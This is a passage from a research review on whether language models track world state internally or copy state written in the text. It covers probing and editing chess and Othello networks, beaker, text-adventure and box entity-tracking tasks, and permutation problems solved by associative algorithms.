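|---|---|---|
| PGN | Nf3 | The square the knight left |
| UCI | g1f3 | The kind of piece |
| UCI with piece names | N g1 f3 | The contents of all other squares |
| FEN | A description of the whole board after the move | The earlier moves |

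As in the lamp stories, a comparison with random weights doesn't rule out copying, and Karvonen's edit doesn't fully rule it out either. If the network held only a copied "N" for the square f3, deleting that copy would also stop the network from moving the knight.

An experiment with UCI avoids this problem, because UCI names a piece only when a pawn reaches the last row and becomes another piece. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, trained a 12-layer network on UCI records of 94 million games and repeated the deletion. The edit raised the total probability the network gave to moves legal on the altered board from 41 to 89 percent. A random vector of the same length left the network's top choice unchanged 98.75 percent of the time, so the effect came from the edit's direction, not its size. To identify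 the piece on a square, this network had to trace the piece back through its moves or carry its identity forward, so the edit very likely changed a value the network had computed.

Davis and colleagues also found that activations for different move sequences leading to the same board were more alike than activations for unrelated sequences, and that the difference grew in later layers. This would be expected if the network represents the current board rather than the moves that led to it. But it is weaker evidence than the edits, because sequences that reach the same board often consist of the same moves in a different order. A fairer comparison would use sequences that share most of their moves but end in different positions.

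### When the decoded board is right and the move is wrong

A network that chooses its moves by consulting an accurate internal board should almost never play an illegal move. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for legal games that lead chess networks to play illegal moves. They trained 24 networks on UCI moves, using six sets of games and four training methods. Networks trained on the larger sets played legal moves more than 99.7 percent of the time in ordinary games. Attacking programs then played White against each network from 1,000 openings. The most successful program always chose the legal move after which the network gave the most probability to an illegal reply.

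This attack succeeded in 97 percent of games against a network trained on 10 million random games by ordinary next-token prediction. That figure includes games in which the network wrongly predicted that the game was over. It played an illegal move in 44.5 percent of games. Networks trained on human games looked more robust, but mostly in familiar positions. Against the one trained on 16 million human games, the attack succeeded just under 40 percent of the time from openings in the training games and 86 percent of the time after 60 random moves.

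A second attacker targeted the board representation by choosing the legal move after which a linear probe read the board least accurately. If the network used the board that the probe read to work out its next move, this should have caused many illegal moves. But against the network trained on 10 million random games, the attack succeeded in 54 percent of games, compared with 67 percent for choosing legal moves at random. The illegal moves also suggest that the networks did not rely on that board, because most of them were illegal on it too. In the six networks trained by ordinary next-token prediction, only 14 to 39 percent of the illegal moves that this attack produced would have been legal on the board that the probe read.

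Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks the decoded board has no causal role in predicting the next token. This claim is stronger than their measurements support, because they decoded the board only from the last layer and never edited the activations. Karvonen's probes were most accurate about three quarters of the way through the network, and Davis and colleagues' probes were most accurate at the seventh and eighth of twelve layers. The network may already have used the board by the last layer, much as BERT appeared to have finished using phrase boundaries by its last layer.

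They also compared two gradients at the last layer. One is the direction of change that would most improve the predicted move, and the other is the direction that would most improve the probe's reading of the board. The two were almost perpendicular. They take this as a sign that the two tasks rely on separate parts of the activations, but even random directions are usually almost perpendicular in a space with 768 dimensions, as this one has.

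The results of the editing experiments and the attacks are compatible. Changing the represented board changes the moves, but a correct representation doesn't guarantee a legal move, because other computations also affect the choice. This fits the shortcuts that Nanda and colleagues suspected in late Othello positions. It also means that a high probe score in a chess network is weaker evidence of how the network will behave than the early results suggested.

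Probe accuracy can also overstate how well the network tracks the board, because at least half of the squares on a chessboard are always empty. In the network trained on 16 million human games, the probe was right about 97 percent of all squares, but only about 92 percent when Balogh and Jelasity left out the empty squares that it had correctly identified as empty.

### Adding piece names to the training text

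All of these networks learned from text with little or no written state. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues had already varied how much state the text contains in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021). They trained transformers with the same design as the smallest GPT-2 on 15,000, 50,000 or 200,000 games, and compared three ways of writing the games.

The first was plain UCI. In the second, *UCI+RAP* (for "randomly annotated piece type"), a letter for the moving piece came before randomly chosen moves, but only during training. Annotating 25 percent of moves worked best on validation games for the two smaller training sets, and 15 percent worked best for the largest. In the third, *UCI+AP* ("always piece type"), the letter came before every move in training and testing. The opening "e2e4 e7e5 g1f3" becomes "P e2 e4 P e7 e5 N g1 f3", where P stands for a pawn.

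Toshniwal and colleagues used the network's next-token predictions, rather than probes trained on its activations, to test whether it tracked the board. Suppose the text is "e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 f1". The next token must be the square the piece on f1 moves to. That piece is a bishop, and b5 is one of its legal squares. If the network predicts g1, it may not have tracked that the piece is a bishop, since bishops can't move sideways. If it predicts g2, it may not have tracked White's pawn on that square.

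Another test measures whether the network tracks a piece's current location. After the same moves, the researchers add the letter N, and the network must output a square from which one of White's knights can move, here f3 or b1. The test works only for networks trained with piece letters. For the RAP networks, N is the only piece letter in the input.

The researchers ran each test on 1,000 positions that arose after 51 to 100 moves in games outside the training set. The figures below give the percentage of answers that were legal when the test asked about the piece that actually moved next:

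| Training games | Ending square, UCI | Ending square, RAP | Ending square, AP | Starting square, RAP | Starting square, AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 87.0 | 91.3 | 99.2 |
| 50,000 | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.7 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| 200,000 | 97.7 | 97.0 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

With 15,000 training games, adding piece names at random raised the share of predicted ending squares that were legal by more than 14 points. With 200,000 games, all three notations gave about the same result. The same pattern held for pieces other than the one that moved next. With 15,000 games, the share for those pieces was 65.5 percent with moves alone (UCI), 80.4 percent with names added at random (RAP) and 78.8 percent with names always added (AP).

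### Why the gain suggests tracking

In the ending-square test, the UCI and RAP networks receive the same text, which contains no piece names, so the RAP network can't be copying them. The names can only have helped by changing its weights during training, so that it now gets more information from the moves alone. The first section separated this effect of training from the effect of a prompt, and here the training effect favors tracking.

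The names might do this because the token after the letter N in the training text is a square that holds a knight. Training therefore directly rewards the network for knowing where the knights are. When only 25 percent of moves include a piece name, a knight may have moved several times since the text last named it, and the network has to follow it through those moves.

Identifying the piece on a square is easier when every move names its piece. Suppose the text contains "N g1 f3" and the network later has to identify the piece on f3. It can find the latest move that ended there and copy the letter from two tokens earlier. In plain UCI, it would have to trace the piece from f3 back to g1 and use the fact that a knight starts there. A piece that has moved five times requires five such steps. So AP training allows a copying method that RAP training allows only some of the time.

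The starting-square results fit this account. When trained on 15,000 games, the AP network was right 99.2 percent of the time and the RAP network 91.3 percent, so having the piece names in the text helped. With 200,000 games the advantage was gone, and by then the RAP network could work out the names from the moves alone.

There are other explanations for the RAP network's gain, though. Extra random tokens might simply make it harder for a network to memorize a small training set. A control with meaningless tokens in place of the names would have tested this, but Toshniwal and colleagues did not include one. Their analysis of the errors does count against it. These are the numbers of errors in 1,000 ending-square predictions by the networks trained on 15,000 games:

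| Notation | Move impossible for that kind of piece | Another piece in the way | King left in check |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI | 168 | 48 | 40 |
| RAP | 20 | 58 | 38 |
| AP | 1 | 99 | 29 |

Almost all of the RAP network's improvement is in the first column, which covers errors where the network misidentifies the piece on the square or gets that piece's movement rule wrong. If random tokens helped in general, the other errors should have fallen too.

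The phrase "or doesn't know how that piece moves" raises a harder problem, because piece names could help a network learn the rules. Training text that marks some moves with B makes it easier to discover that bishops move diagonally, and a network that knows the rules better will predict more legal squares even if it tracks the pieces no better. The starting-square test more directly measures whether a network knows where the pieces are, but it doesn't work on the UCI network, so it can't provide a comparison with a network trained without names. Probing both networks' activations for piece types would resolve much of this uncertainty, though Toshniwal and colleagues considered it an advantage that their method needs no such probe.

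Their prompts also can't show when a network computes the state. The network might keep a running record of every piece, or it might look for the bishop only when "f1" appears. In one experiment, they trained networks in which attention at each layer reached back only 50 tokens, or 25 moves. Information about older moves could still arrive in stages through the 12 layers, so a network that kept an up-to-date board in its activations could pass that board along. Yet the share of legal ending squares fell from 92.9 percent with full attention to 86.0 percent when there were 50,000 training games, and from 97.7 to 95.8 percent when there were 200,000. Networks with full attention therefore seem to benefit from attending directly to old moves. But passing a board along in stages may be hard to learn, so this result doesn't rule out a running record.

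Balogh and Jelasity trained half of their 24 networks jointly with a linear probe that read the board, so that the probe's errors adjusted the network's weights as well as its own. In the network trained on 10 million random games, this raised the probe's accuracy from 95.5 percent to almost exactly 100 percent. It did not improve the network's moves, since the share of legal moves in ordinary games was 99.86 percent without joint training and 99.85 percent with it, and the strongest attack succeeded about equally often.

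This need not conflict with the benefit of piece names. Balogh and Jelasity's smallest training set had 500,000 games, and in the earlier study the benefit for ending squares had already disappeared at 200,000. Also, the network has to use the piece names in the text to predict the next square, whereas training it jointly with a probe only requires it to encode the board in its last layer, which it can do without using the board for anything else.

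### What happens when the names are always there

The AP network is the closest these experiments come to testing the central question, because its text always contains a written state that it can copy. Its results don't show that it stopped tracking pieces, because the piece names were present and correct in every AP test, so copying and tracking would give the same answers.

Toshniwal and colleagues never tested the model with false piece names, such as a B before a knight's move. They came close to testing it without names. At a RAP rate of 100 percent, every training move carries a name, as in AP, but the test games contain none. For this setting, they report only that the perplexity, a measure of how badly a network predicts text, was too high to fit on their graph.

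Removing the piece names at test time also makes the text very unfamiliar to the network, so this result does not prove that a network with constant access to the names never learns to do without them. In the training text, a starting square always follows a piece name. In the test games, it follows the previous move, where the network has only ever seen piece names. The researchers excluded the names from its predictions when they computed the perplexity, so the result depended on how the network ranked squares at a point where it had never been trained to predict one. It would do badly there even if it knew where every piece was. The rate of legal ending squares would have been a more informative measure, because ending squares follow starting squares in both formats, but the paper does not report it for this network.

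A piece name gives only a small part of the state of a chess game. It identifies the piece that is moving but not which other squares are occupied, and the network needs that information to tell whether a rook's path is clear. If naming the piece on every move discouraged tracking, the network might make more moves along blocked paths. With 15,000 training games, the AP network made 99 of these errors, compared with 48 for the UCI network.

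The difference is smaller than the raw numbers suggest. The researchers put each wrong answer in only one category, so the 168 predictions in which the UCI network chose a move the piece cannot make could not also count as blocked paths. Without those predictions, the UCI network chose a blocked path in 5.8 percent of the remaining cases and the RAP network in 5.9 percent. The AP network still did so in 9.9 percent.

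There is slight evidence that networks given a piece name on every move (AP) tracked the rest of the board less well. With 50,000 training games, the corrected error rates were 3.0 percent for UCI and 3.6 percent for AP, and with 200,000 they were 1.0 and 1.3 percent. I would not rely much on this difference, because each figure comes from one trained network, AP games also contain half again as many tokens, and the gap shrinks with more data. In tests on pieces other than the one that moved next, the AP network trained on 200,000 games made 13 of these errors, compared with 26 for the UCI network.

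### Full boards compared with lists of moves

FEN notation lists the contents of a chessboard row by row, so a model given it doesn't have to work out where the pieces are. It then gives whose turn it is and a few facts that the board doesn't show, such as whether each side may still castle. In *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, Junkin and Nathanson (2025) compared networks trained on FEN boards with one trained on PGN moves.

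All three networks played legal moves nearly 100 percent of the time, but they differed in how often they played the move ranked best by Stockfish, a leading chess program. The network trained on lists of moves did so 40 percent of the time. A version of Llama, a pretrained language model, that was trained further on FEN boards reached 58 percent. A network trained from scratch on FEN, with bidirectional attention, reached just over 60 percent. Their estimated Elo ratings, the usual scale of chess strength, were about 2000, 2630 and 2680, respectively.

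Junkin and Nathanson explain the gap by the amount of work involved. A network trained on moves has to work out the board from the list of moves and then choose a move, while a network trained on boards only has to choose a move. They present this as an intuition, not a proof.

This account is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The FEN networks learned from positions labeled with Stockfish's best move. The PGN network learned to continue games in which Stockfish played White against opponents of varying strength, so it was partly trained to predict weaker moves. Llama was also much larger than the PGN network, had already been trained on other text, and received a list of the legal moves in its prompt. Each network was trained only once. Any of these factors could account for some of the gap.

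Even a perfectly controlled comparison would measure how useful a written board is, not whether it replaces tracking. A network that receives only a FEN board has no history to follow, which is why Junkin and Nathanson's FEN networks can't avoid a draw by threefold repetition. Junkin and Nathanson did not probe any of the networks, and no published study appears to have probed matched networks on both formats.

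Existing benchmarks test only models that are given moves without the board. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) uses 10 million games to train and test networks on recovering the exact board from a list of moves. It also describes an earlier benchmark, PGN-to-FEN, that sets the same task for pretrained language models. Both require the network to produce the board, so neither can show what happens when the text already supplies it.

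Probing a network trained on FEN would not help much, because the text has a letter for each piece on the board and the probe could copy it. A better test would give the board and then several more moves. The FEN would be out of date on the squares those moves change, so a probe that reads the right piece there can't simply be copying from the text. Researchers could then compare the result with that of a network of the same size trained on the same games written only as moves. If the network trained with boards did worse on the changed squares, that would be direct evidence that writing the board weakens tracking. The later moves would have to be in UCI, since the piece letters in PGN would reveal most of the answers.

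## Beakers and boxes whose opening contents are written down

Each text in the tasks below begins by stating the opening contents, because they differ from text to text, unlike the opening position in chess. The text then describes changes. Each change makes part of the opening statement outdated and leaves the rest true, so a model can answer many of the questions by copying from that statement.

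### Beakers and text adventures

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, ran an early test of this kind on two small transformers, BART and T5. (A different Li led the Othello study.) Each text in their main task, Alchemy, begins by stating what seven beakers hold, such as two units of green liquid in the first. Human-written instructions follow, such as to drain a beaker, pour one into another or mix the contents. Li and colleagues trained each model further to predict the next instruction. They then froze its weights and trained a linear probe to identify what each beaker held after the instructions.

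The probe read the activations on the words that stated the beaker's opening contents. Those activations can carry the current state even after the statement is out of date, because BART and T5 each have an *encoder*, a part that processes the whole input with attention running in both directions. A later "pour" can therefore change the vector on "green". The same probe could not have worked on the models described so far, because in those models later words can't affect an earlier token's activations.

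The probe correctly identified the contents of 75.0 percent of the beakers in BART and 75.5 percent in T5. To see how much of this accuracy could come from copying, Li and colleagues computed a *no-change baseline*, which always predicts the opening contents. It was correct for about 62.7 percent of the beakers. A probe on a network with random weights scored 64.9 percent. In BART, the probe was wrong about 13.3 percent of the beakers that had not changed and 44.6 percent of those that had. It therefore identified the contents of more than half of the changed beakers correctly, which copying the opening contents can't explain.

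When the probe could read only one token, it did best, as expected, on the color word in the beaker's own opening statement. On tokens from the statements about other beakers, it did barely better than always guessing the most common final state.

The second task used TextWorld, a program that generates simple text adventures. Each text describes a room and then lists a player's actions and the game's responses. The probe had to judge whether statements such as "the chest is open" were true, false or unknown. It judged every statement correctly for 95.2 percent of objects and object pairs in BART and 96.9 percent in T5, compared with 74.1 percent for the no-change baseline. The information was less tied to particular words in this task, as the score fell by only one to three points when the probe read an object's state from mentions of an unrelated object.

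Li and colleagues then tested whether the models use the information the probe decodes, in a version of the beaker task with computer-generated instructions. They ran the encoder on two texts with the same opening statement. The first text ended by draining all of the first beaker, and the second by draining all of the second beaker. In the activations from the first text, they replaced the vectors for the opening statement's description of the second beaker with those from the second text. If these vectors carry the state, the model should now treat both beakers as empty and not suggest pouring, draining or mixing either one.

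In BART, 57.7 percent of the next instructions were compatible with two empty beakers, compared with 20.4 and 16.1 percent for the two original runs. In T5, the share was 75.4 percent, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 percent. In a model that reads only from left to right, the two sets of vectors would have been identical, so swapping them would have changed nothing.

### Final states that one instruction gives away

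A beaker's contents can change without a model having to combine the change with the opening statement. After "Drain the fourth beaker", the fourth beaker is empty whatever it held before. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, reanalyzed the beaker results with this in mind:

| Final state of the beaker | Share of beakers tested | What is enough to know it |
|---|---|---|
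| Same as at the opening | 62.7% | The opening statement |
| Empty, after holding liquid | 24.9% | Usually one instruction |
| Changed, but not to empty | 12.4% | The opening statement and the instructions together |

The probe was right for 86.8 percent of the beakers in the first two rows combined and only 3.1 percent of those in the last. The error rates Li and colleagues reported for BART fit this. If both analyses describe the same probe, it was right for roughly 81 percent of the emptied beakers and almost none of the other changed ones. It also guessed "empty" too often, which accounted for 63.2 percent of its wrong answers.

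This removes most of the evidence that the linear probe had found a computed state, but it doesn't show that the activations lacked one. Li and colleagues also trained a BART decoder to write out the final state from the same activations. It got all seven beakers right in 53.5 percent of cases, compared with 7.55 percent for the linear probe. Because the decoder is a full transformer component with its own attention, it may have worked out part of the answer itself. It never got all seven right from the activations of a network with random weights, so the trained activations helped, but they may have helped by representing the instructions clearly rather than by representing their result.

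Kim and Schuster raise similar objections to the other experiments. In the text adventures, some statements are true in every game, such as that the chest of drawers is in the bedroom. For statements that vary, guessing the most common answer from the training games is still right 88.5 percent of the time, so the probe's 96.9 percent is less impressive than it looks. In the swapping experiment, the last instruction always drained a beaker completely. The result shows that "drain" alters the vectors on the opening words and that the model's next instruction depends on them. Testing whether those vectors hold a beaker's contents in general would require instructions that leave some liquid behind.

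### The box task

Kim and Schuster built a task in which no single phrase should reveal the answer. Each text states the contents of seven boxes and then gives up to 12 operations, which put objects into a box, remove them or move them to another box. No operation simply empties a box. A program picks the objects at random from 100 common nouns, so knowing where such things are usually kept does not help. The task includes a question about every box at the start and after each operation, so a sequence of 12 operations has 91 questions.

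They also reported accuracy separately for boxes whose contents differed from the opening statement. GPT-3 and two versions of Flan-T5 mostly repeated the opening contents, so they did well on unchanged boxes and badly on changed ones. But GPT-3.5 consistently did better than a baseline that guesses among the objects mentioned together with the box. After seven operations on the same box, it still listed the exact contents more than a quarter of the time.

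The better models had all trained on large amounts of program code. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) extended the comparison to openly available models and attributed the improvement to code training. But a model that does poorly on boxes may still be able to track other things. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) used more natural stories and found that models did far better than the box results had suggested, without the size or code training that had seemed necessary in earlier work. It argues that following objects through numbered boxes is unlike the way readers keep track of changes in ordinary language.

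The standard box task is a weak test for the question of written state because every operation names both the object and the box. After "Move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1", the apple is in Box 1 until another phrase names it. The last phrase about an object therefore always gives its current location, and a model never has to combine several operations to find it. To list what is in Box 1, a model can look for phrases that mention Box 1 and leave out any object that a later phrase took away. The lamp is different, because "Cara presses the switch" doesn't reveal whether the lamp is on.

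Kim and Schuster also wrote a version that blocks this method by including operations such as "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 6", which don't name the objects, so the model has to work out what Box 2 held at that moment. GPT-3.5 did better than guessing here too, but its advantage shrank quickly as operations accumulated. When Kim and Schuster trained T5 directly on the tasks, it became almost perfect on the standard version and slightly less accurate on this one. Nearly all its mistakes were on questions that depended on an operation with unnamed objects.

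### Probes for all the boxes and for one box

Tang and colleagues examined what happens inside models during the standard task, mostly in CodeLlama-13B. They used Llama-3.1-70B, which is better at long sequences, to check the results for several operations, and the much smaller Gemma-2-2B to check how models handle a single added object. They also reworded the opening statement from "Box 1 contains the apple" to "The apple is in Box 1". Because the question ends with "Box 1 contains the", the old wording would have let a model answer by continuing a phrase it had already seen.

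The study's 100 *global probes*, one for each object, test for a record of where every object is. Each picks one of the seven boxes or "nowhere". The 100 *local probes* decide only whether an object is in the box that the question names. The study also used the mention probes described earlier, one for each object. Suppose that the clock is in Box 2, the text has removed the jar from Box 2, and the question is about Box 1. For the clock, the global probe should answer "Box 2" and the local probe "no". For the jar, the global probe should answer "nowhere" and the local probe "no". The mention probes should answer "yes" for both objects.

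All three kinds of probe read the last token of the question, "the". Since a text names few of the 100 objects, a probe could score well by treating every object as absent, so Tang and colleagues also measured accuracy on the mentioned objects alone. On that measure, the global probes for CodeLlama-13B stayed below 0.3, while the local probes came close to 0.9. The mention probes also did well, so this token carried information about which objects in other boxes had been named, but not about where they were. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

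Many objects never leave the location given in the opening statement, and the text names the latest location of the rest. Copying those locations into the last token would have been enough for the global probes to score far above 0.3. So the last token doesn't hold even a copy of the full written state, and the model seems to look up only the part the question is about.

The local result is weaker than its 0.9 accuracy suggests. An object can be in only one of seven boxes, so a local probe that always answers "no" is right roughly 85 percent of the time about mentioned objects. An appendix gives more informative figures. At the box number in the question, the local probes found 36 percent of the objects that were in the box, and 9 percent of the objects they reported were there. A word or two later, at "the", they found 63 percent, and 57 percent of the objects they reported were there. This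 jump is better evidence than the 0.9 accuracy for the claim that the model gathers the contents at the very end.

Part of the jump may come from the model preparing its next word. After "Box 1 contains the", the next word should be an object in Box 1, so a probe that detects the upcoming word will often be right about the box. Han and colleagues found the same effect in written reasoning, where an answer became easy to decode only shortly before the model wrote it. The local probes therefore show that the model has selected an object to name for Box 1, which its answer would also show.

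### What the failed probes cannot rule out

The global probes are a demanding test because they look for the contents of every box in one vector at the end of the text. A model could store the contents of Box 2 at the last token that mentions Box 2 and those of Box 5 elsewhere, then use attention to retrieve whichever the question needs. The probes would fail on such a model even though it had tracked every box.

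Tang and colleagues tested for this by training probes on the box numbers in the operations. After "Put the watch into Box 1", for example, the activations at "1" should reveal everything in Box 1, not just the watch. In CodeLlama-13B, the probes found 29 percent of the objects in the box, and only 13 percent of the objects they predicted were actually there. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 51 and 15 percent. Tang and colleagues also tried probing the other tokens of the question and the period after the last operation, but none worked as well as "the".

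These checks make a running record less likely, but the checks on the operations covered only the last layer. Tang and colleagues chose that layer because the probes at "the" had worked best near the end of the network. However, the late layers are where a model computes its next word, and it doesn't have to give an answer at a box number inside an operation. A record kept at that box number for later use might be clearest in the middle layers, as the board was in the chess networks. The same study found its clearest signs of removed objects around layers 5 to 10.

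All these probes were also linear, and in Othello a linear probe failed to recover the colors of the discs until researchers relabeled them as "mine" and "yours". The amount of training data may matter as well. Tang and colleagues trained the global and local probes on about 5,000 texts, each naming only about a tenth of the objects, so each global probe had roughly 500 relevant examples for learning eight classes. The local probes did better with the same texts, but their distinction was easier to learn.

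The prompts may be a bigger limitation. Tang and colleagues gave the models no instructions or worked examples before the texts they probed, and the models often failed at the task. CodeLlama-13B listed the exact contents of only 12.6 percent of non-empty boxes that one operation had affected, and 28.5 percent of those that two had affected. On boxes that one operation had affected, this time including empty ones, Llama-3.1-70B scored 28.8 percent without worked examples and 91.3 percent with two. A model that usually fails to list a box's contents may well have no record of all seven boxes, and it is unclear whether Llama-3.1-70B builds one when it succeeds with worked examples. Other measurements in the study suggest that worked examples can change how a model handles removals.

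In another experiment, Tang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using only texts where the model answered correctly. They looked for step-by-step tracking across layers instead of across tokens. If the model applied the operations one after another at the last token, probes for the contents of the box before an operation should work best in earlier layers than probes for its final contents. They found no such order in either model and concluded that the models combine the operations in parallel, unlike the networks trained on permutation problems described in the next section.

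### Finding a position and copying the word there

Tang and colleagues traced how CodeLlama-13B finds an object that the text has put into a box. They replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output from a text with different objects, and measured how far the probability of the right object fell. The heads that mattered formed a chain of four groups, which earlier research had already found for boxes whose contents never change:

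1. At the earlier mention of the box number, heads in the early layers record where in the text the object stands.
2. At the box number in the question, heads in the middle layers fetch this position.
3. At the last token, other middle-layer heads receive the position from the box number.
4. In later layers, heads at the last token attend to the word at that position and make it more likely as the next word.

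Until the last step, the chain carries a position rather than an object. To confirm this, Tang and colleagues took last-token activations from a second text, which had different objects and listed the phrases in a different order, and inserted them into the middle layers of the original run. The model then tended to name the objects at the transferred positions in the original text, not the objects from the second text. The model therefore copies its answer from the context, and its internal computation consists mostly of working out which word to copy.

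Objects from the opening statement and objects added later go through similar chains of attention heads. The chains share many heads at the last token but use mostly different ones in the early steps. CodeLlama-13B has trouble combining the two sets of objects. In texts with one added object or group of objects, the first object it named was right 91 percent of the time, but the whole list was right only 19 percent of the time. It usually named only the opening objects or only the added ones. This is expected if two look-ups compete, whereas a model that kept an up-to-date list for each box should not often leave out half of it.

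### The remove tag

After "Remove the jar from Box 2", a model can't identify the box's contents just by finding names near the box number, because the jar's name is still in the opening statement. Tang and colleagues found that the model suppresses removed objects with what they call a *remove tag*, a signal in the activations at the object's name in the removal phrase.

They first compared the model's scores for each possible next word with and without a removal phrase in the text. Adding the phrase raised the scores of most objects, but those of removed objects rose less, so they fell behind the others. A smaller effect appeared even when the phrase removed the object from a box that the question was not about. The model seemed to suppress the object everywhere instead of recording that it had left one box.

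To locate the signal, they trained 700 probes, one for each pair of an object and a box, to tell whether the object had never been in the box, was in it, or had been removed. The erasure experiments discussed earlier used these probes, and only erasing the signal at the object's name made CodeLlama-13B list the object again. The same held in Llama-3.1-70B. The tag that affects the answer therefore marks the object without specifying a box. This never causes an error in the standard task, because no object occurs twice and an object removed from its box is no longer in any box.

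The tags also do not accumulate into a record of what has been removed. If one phrase removes the apple and a later one removes the banana, a model that updated a running state would still have the apple's removal available at the second phrase. Probes for such earlier changes did little better than guessing among the three answers.

If removal works this way, it should fail whenever the box matters. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three such cases. In the first, the hat is in Box 3, the text removes a hat from Box 0, and the question is about Box 3. In the second, there is a pill in both Box 0 and Box 3, and the text removes the one in Box 0. In the third, the text removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it into Box 0. The table shows how often the models wrongly left the object out, and how often erasing the tag at the best layer brought it back:

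| Case | Left out, CodeLlama-13B | Left out, Llama-3.1-70B | Restored, CodeLlama-13B | Restored, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from a box that does not hold the object | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Same kind of object in two boxes | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Object removed and then put back | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The case with two pills is the clearest test. A reader told to remove a hat from a box that has no hat might suppose that the text meant the other box, so leaving the hat out is not plainly wrong. A similar misreading can't explain errors with two pills, yet CodeLlama-13B still dropped the wrong pill more than half of the time. Erasing the tag usually restored that pill, which links the error to the proposed mechanism and not just to a weak model.

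Llama-3.1-70B almost never left out an object that the text had put back, so it must take the order of events into account to some extent. It could do this by giving priority to the last phrase about the peach, without keeping a running record of the boxes. Its 50 percent restoration rate in that row means little because it is based on only about three cases, or 1 percent of 300 texts.

The tendency to remove objects everywhere does not seem to come from training on code. Tang and colleagues found signs of it in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, which they class as models without code training, but not in Llama-2-7B. They could not determine how the last token picks up the tag. If the tag worked through positions, as added objects do, then after the removal phrase was transplanted from a text with a different order, the model should have suppressed the object at the transferred position. It did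 so at most about 15 percent of the time.

### Whether naming the objects discourages tracking

Tang and colleagues suspect that naming every object discourages step-by-step tracking. For instance, "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1" already contains the answer to a later question about the apple, so a model can put off finding the apple until the question comes. This conjecture, which they did not test directly, is the closest that research on boxes comes to the claim that written state replaces internal tracking.

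To support their argument, Tang and colleagues contrast their models with small networks that other researchers had trained on permutation problems, where each new state has to be worked out from the one before and the text doesn't name the result. Those networks computed states in stages across their layers. But they had also been fine-tuned on that one task, whereas Tang and colleagues studied general models with no training on boxes. Either the task or the training could explain why only the small networks computed states in stages.

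The T5 results fit the conjecture. A model that had learned to find the last phrase about each object would do almost perfectly on the standard task and go wrong mainly where an operation doesn't name the objects, as T5 did. But T5 would make the same errors if it tracked the boxes and had trouble only with moving several objects at once. The beaker results also show that leaving an operation's result unstated doesn't guarantee that a model will track it. "Pour the last red beaker into beaker 1" doesn't state what beaker 1 will hold, yet the linear probe found the contents of only 3.1 percent of the beakers that changed without becoming empty. That task also requires adding amounts and knowing how colors mix, so the models may have failed for other reasons.

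The texts for a direct test already exist. Kim and Schuster's version with "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 6" could be paired with one that describes the same events and names every object. Running the probes on both versions would show whether the representation at a box number holds more information about the box's contents when the moves don't name them. In Kim and Schuster's version, no phrase puts the tea and Box 6 together, so a probe that found the tea in Box 6 at the "6" ending the move could not have copied that pairing from the text. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) trains models on texts of up to 32 operations in which moves never name the objects, but it measures only whether their answers are right.

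The conjecture could also be about training, in which case comparing two prompts would not be enough. Ordinary text usually names the objects being moved, so a model may have learned to look them up and may keep doing so when a prompt leaves the names out. The two prompts could then show no difference even if the conjecture were true. To test it, researchers would have to train one network on texts that name the objects and another on texts that don't, then probe both on the same texts with unnamed moves.

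## Permutation problems solved without written intermediate states

Every move in a permutation problem refers to positions rather than objects, as in "swap whatever is in the first two places." A model therefore can't find an object by looking for the last phrase that mentions it.

### Three objects and three swaps

A *permutation* is a rearrangement of a fixed number of objects. The model receives a list of permutations and, after each one, must output the arrangement that results from applying all of them so far in order. This result is the *product* of the permutations. Suppose three objects start in the order A B C:

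| Input token | What it does | Arrangement afterwards | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 213 | Swaps the first two places | B A C | 213 |
| 132 | Swaps the last two places | B C A | 312 |
| 213 | Swaps the first two places | C B A | 321 |

The digits of an input token give the new places of the objects in the first, second and third places. The digits of an output give the current places of A, B and C. The order of the moves matters, because swapping the last two places before the first two would have given C A B instead of B C A. The set of all six permutations of three objects is called $S_3$, and the set of all 120 permutations of five objects is called $S_5$.

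A permutation's *parity* is odd if producing it takes an odd number of swaps, and even otherwise. Parity behaves like the lamp, since each swap reverses it and the order of the swaps doesn't matter. After three swaps the parity is odd, so the arrangement must be B A C, A C B or C B A.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models on lists of 100 permutations from $S_3$ or $S_5$. They generated a million lists and kept a tenth of them for analysis. Most experiments began with Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model already trained on ordinary text, and others used GPT-2 or untrained networks. Training compared the model's output with the correct state after every permutation but never put that state into the input, so the model could not read its earlier answers. The trained models were almost always right on lists up to about the training length, but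 their accuracy fell steeply on longer lists.

### Combining neighbors in a tree

Pythia-160M must solve lists of 100 permutations without the most obvious method, which is to update the arrangement one permutation at a time. In a transformer, each update has to read the previous state from an earlier layer, so 100 updates would take about 100 layers, and Pythia-160M has only 12.

A shorter method uses the fact that neighboring permutations can be combined before anyone knows the arrangement they will act on. In the example, the second and third swaps together move the last object to the front. Applying that one rearrangement to B A C gives C B A. Let $a_t$ be the permutation at position $t$, counting from zero, and $h_{t,l}$ the product that the activations hold there after layer $l$. Then

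$$h_{t,0} = a_t, \qquad h_{t,l} = h_{t-2^{l-1},\,l-1}\; h_{t,\,l-1}$$

and each layer doubles the stretch of the list that a position covers. When the stretch reaches the start of the list, the position holds the current state. This takes three layers for 8 permutations, four for 16 and seven for 100. Before that, the activations record what a stretch of the list does to any arrangement, but not where A is.

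Li and colleagues call this the *associative algorithm*. They found that some models instead use a *parity-associative algorithm*, which works out the parity in the early layers and uses a tree of this kind for the rest of the answer. They compared both with two other methods by working out what a probe should find under each:

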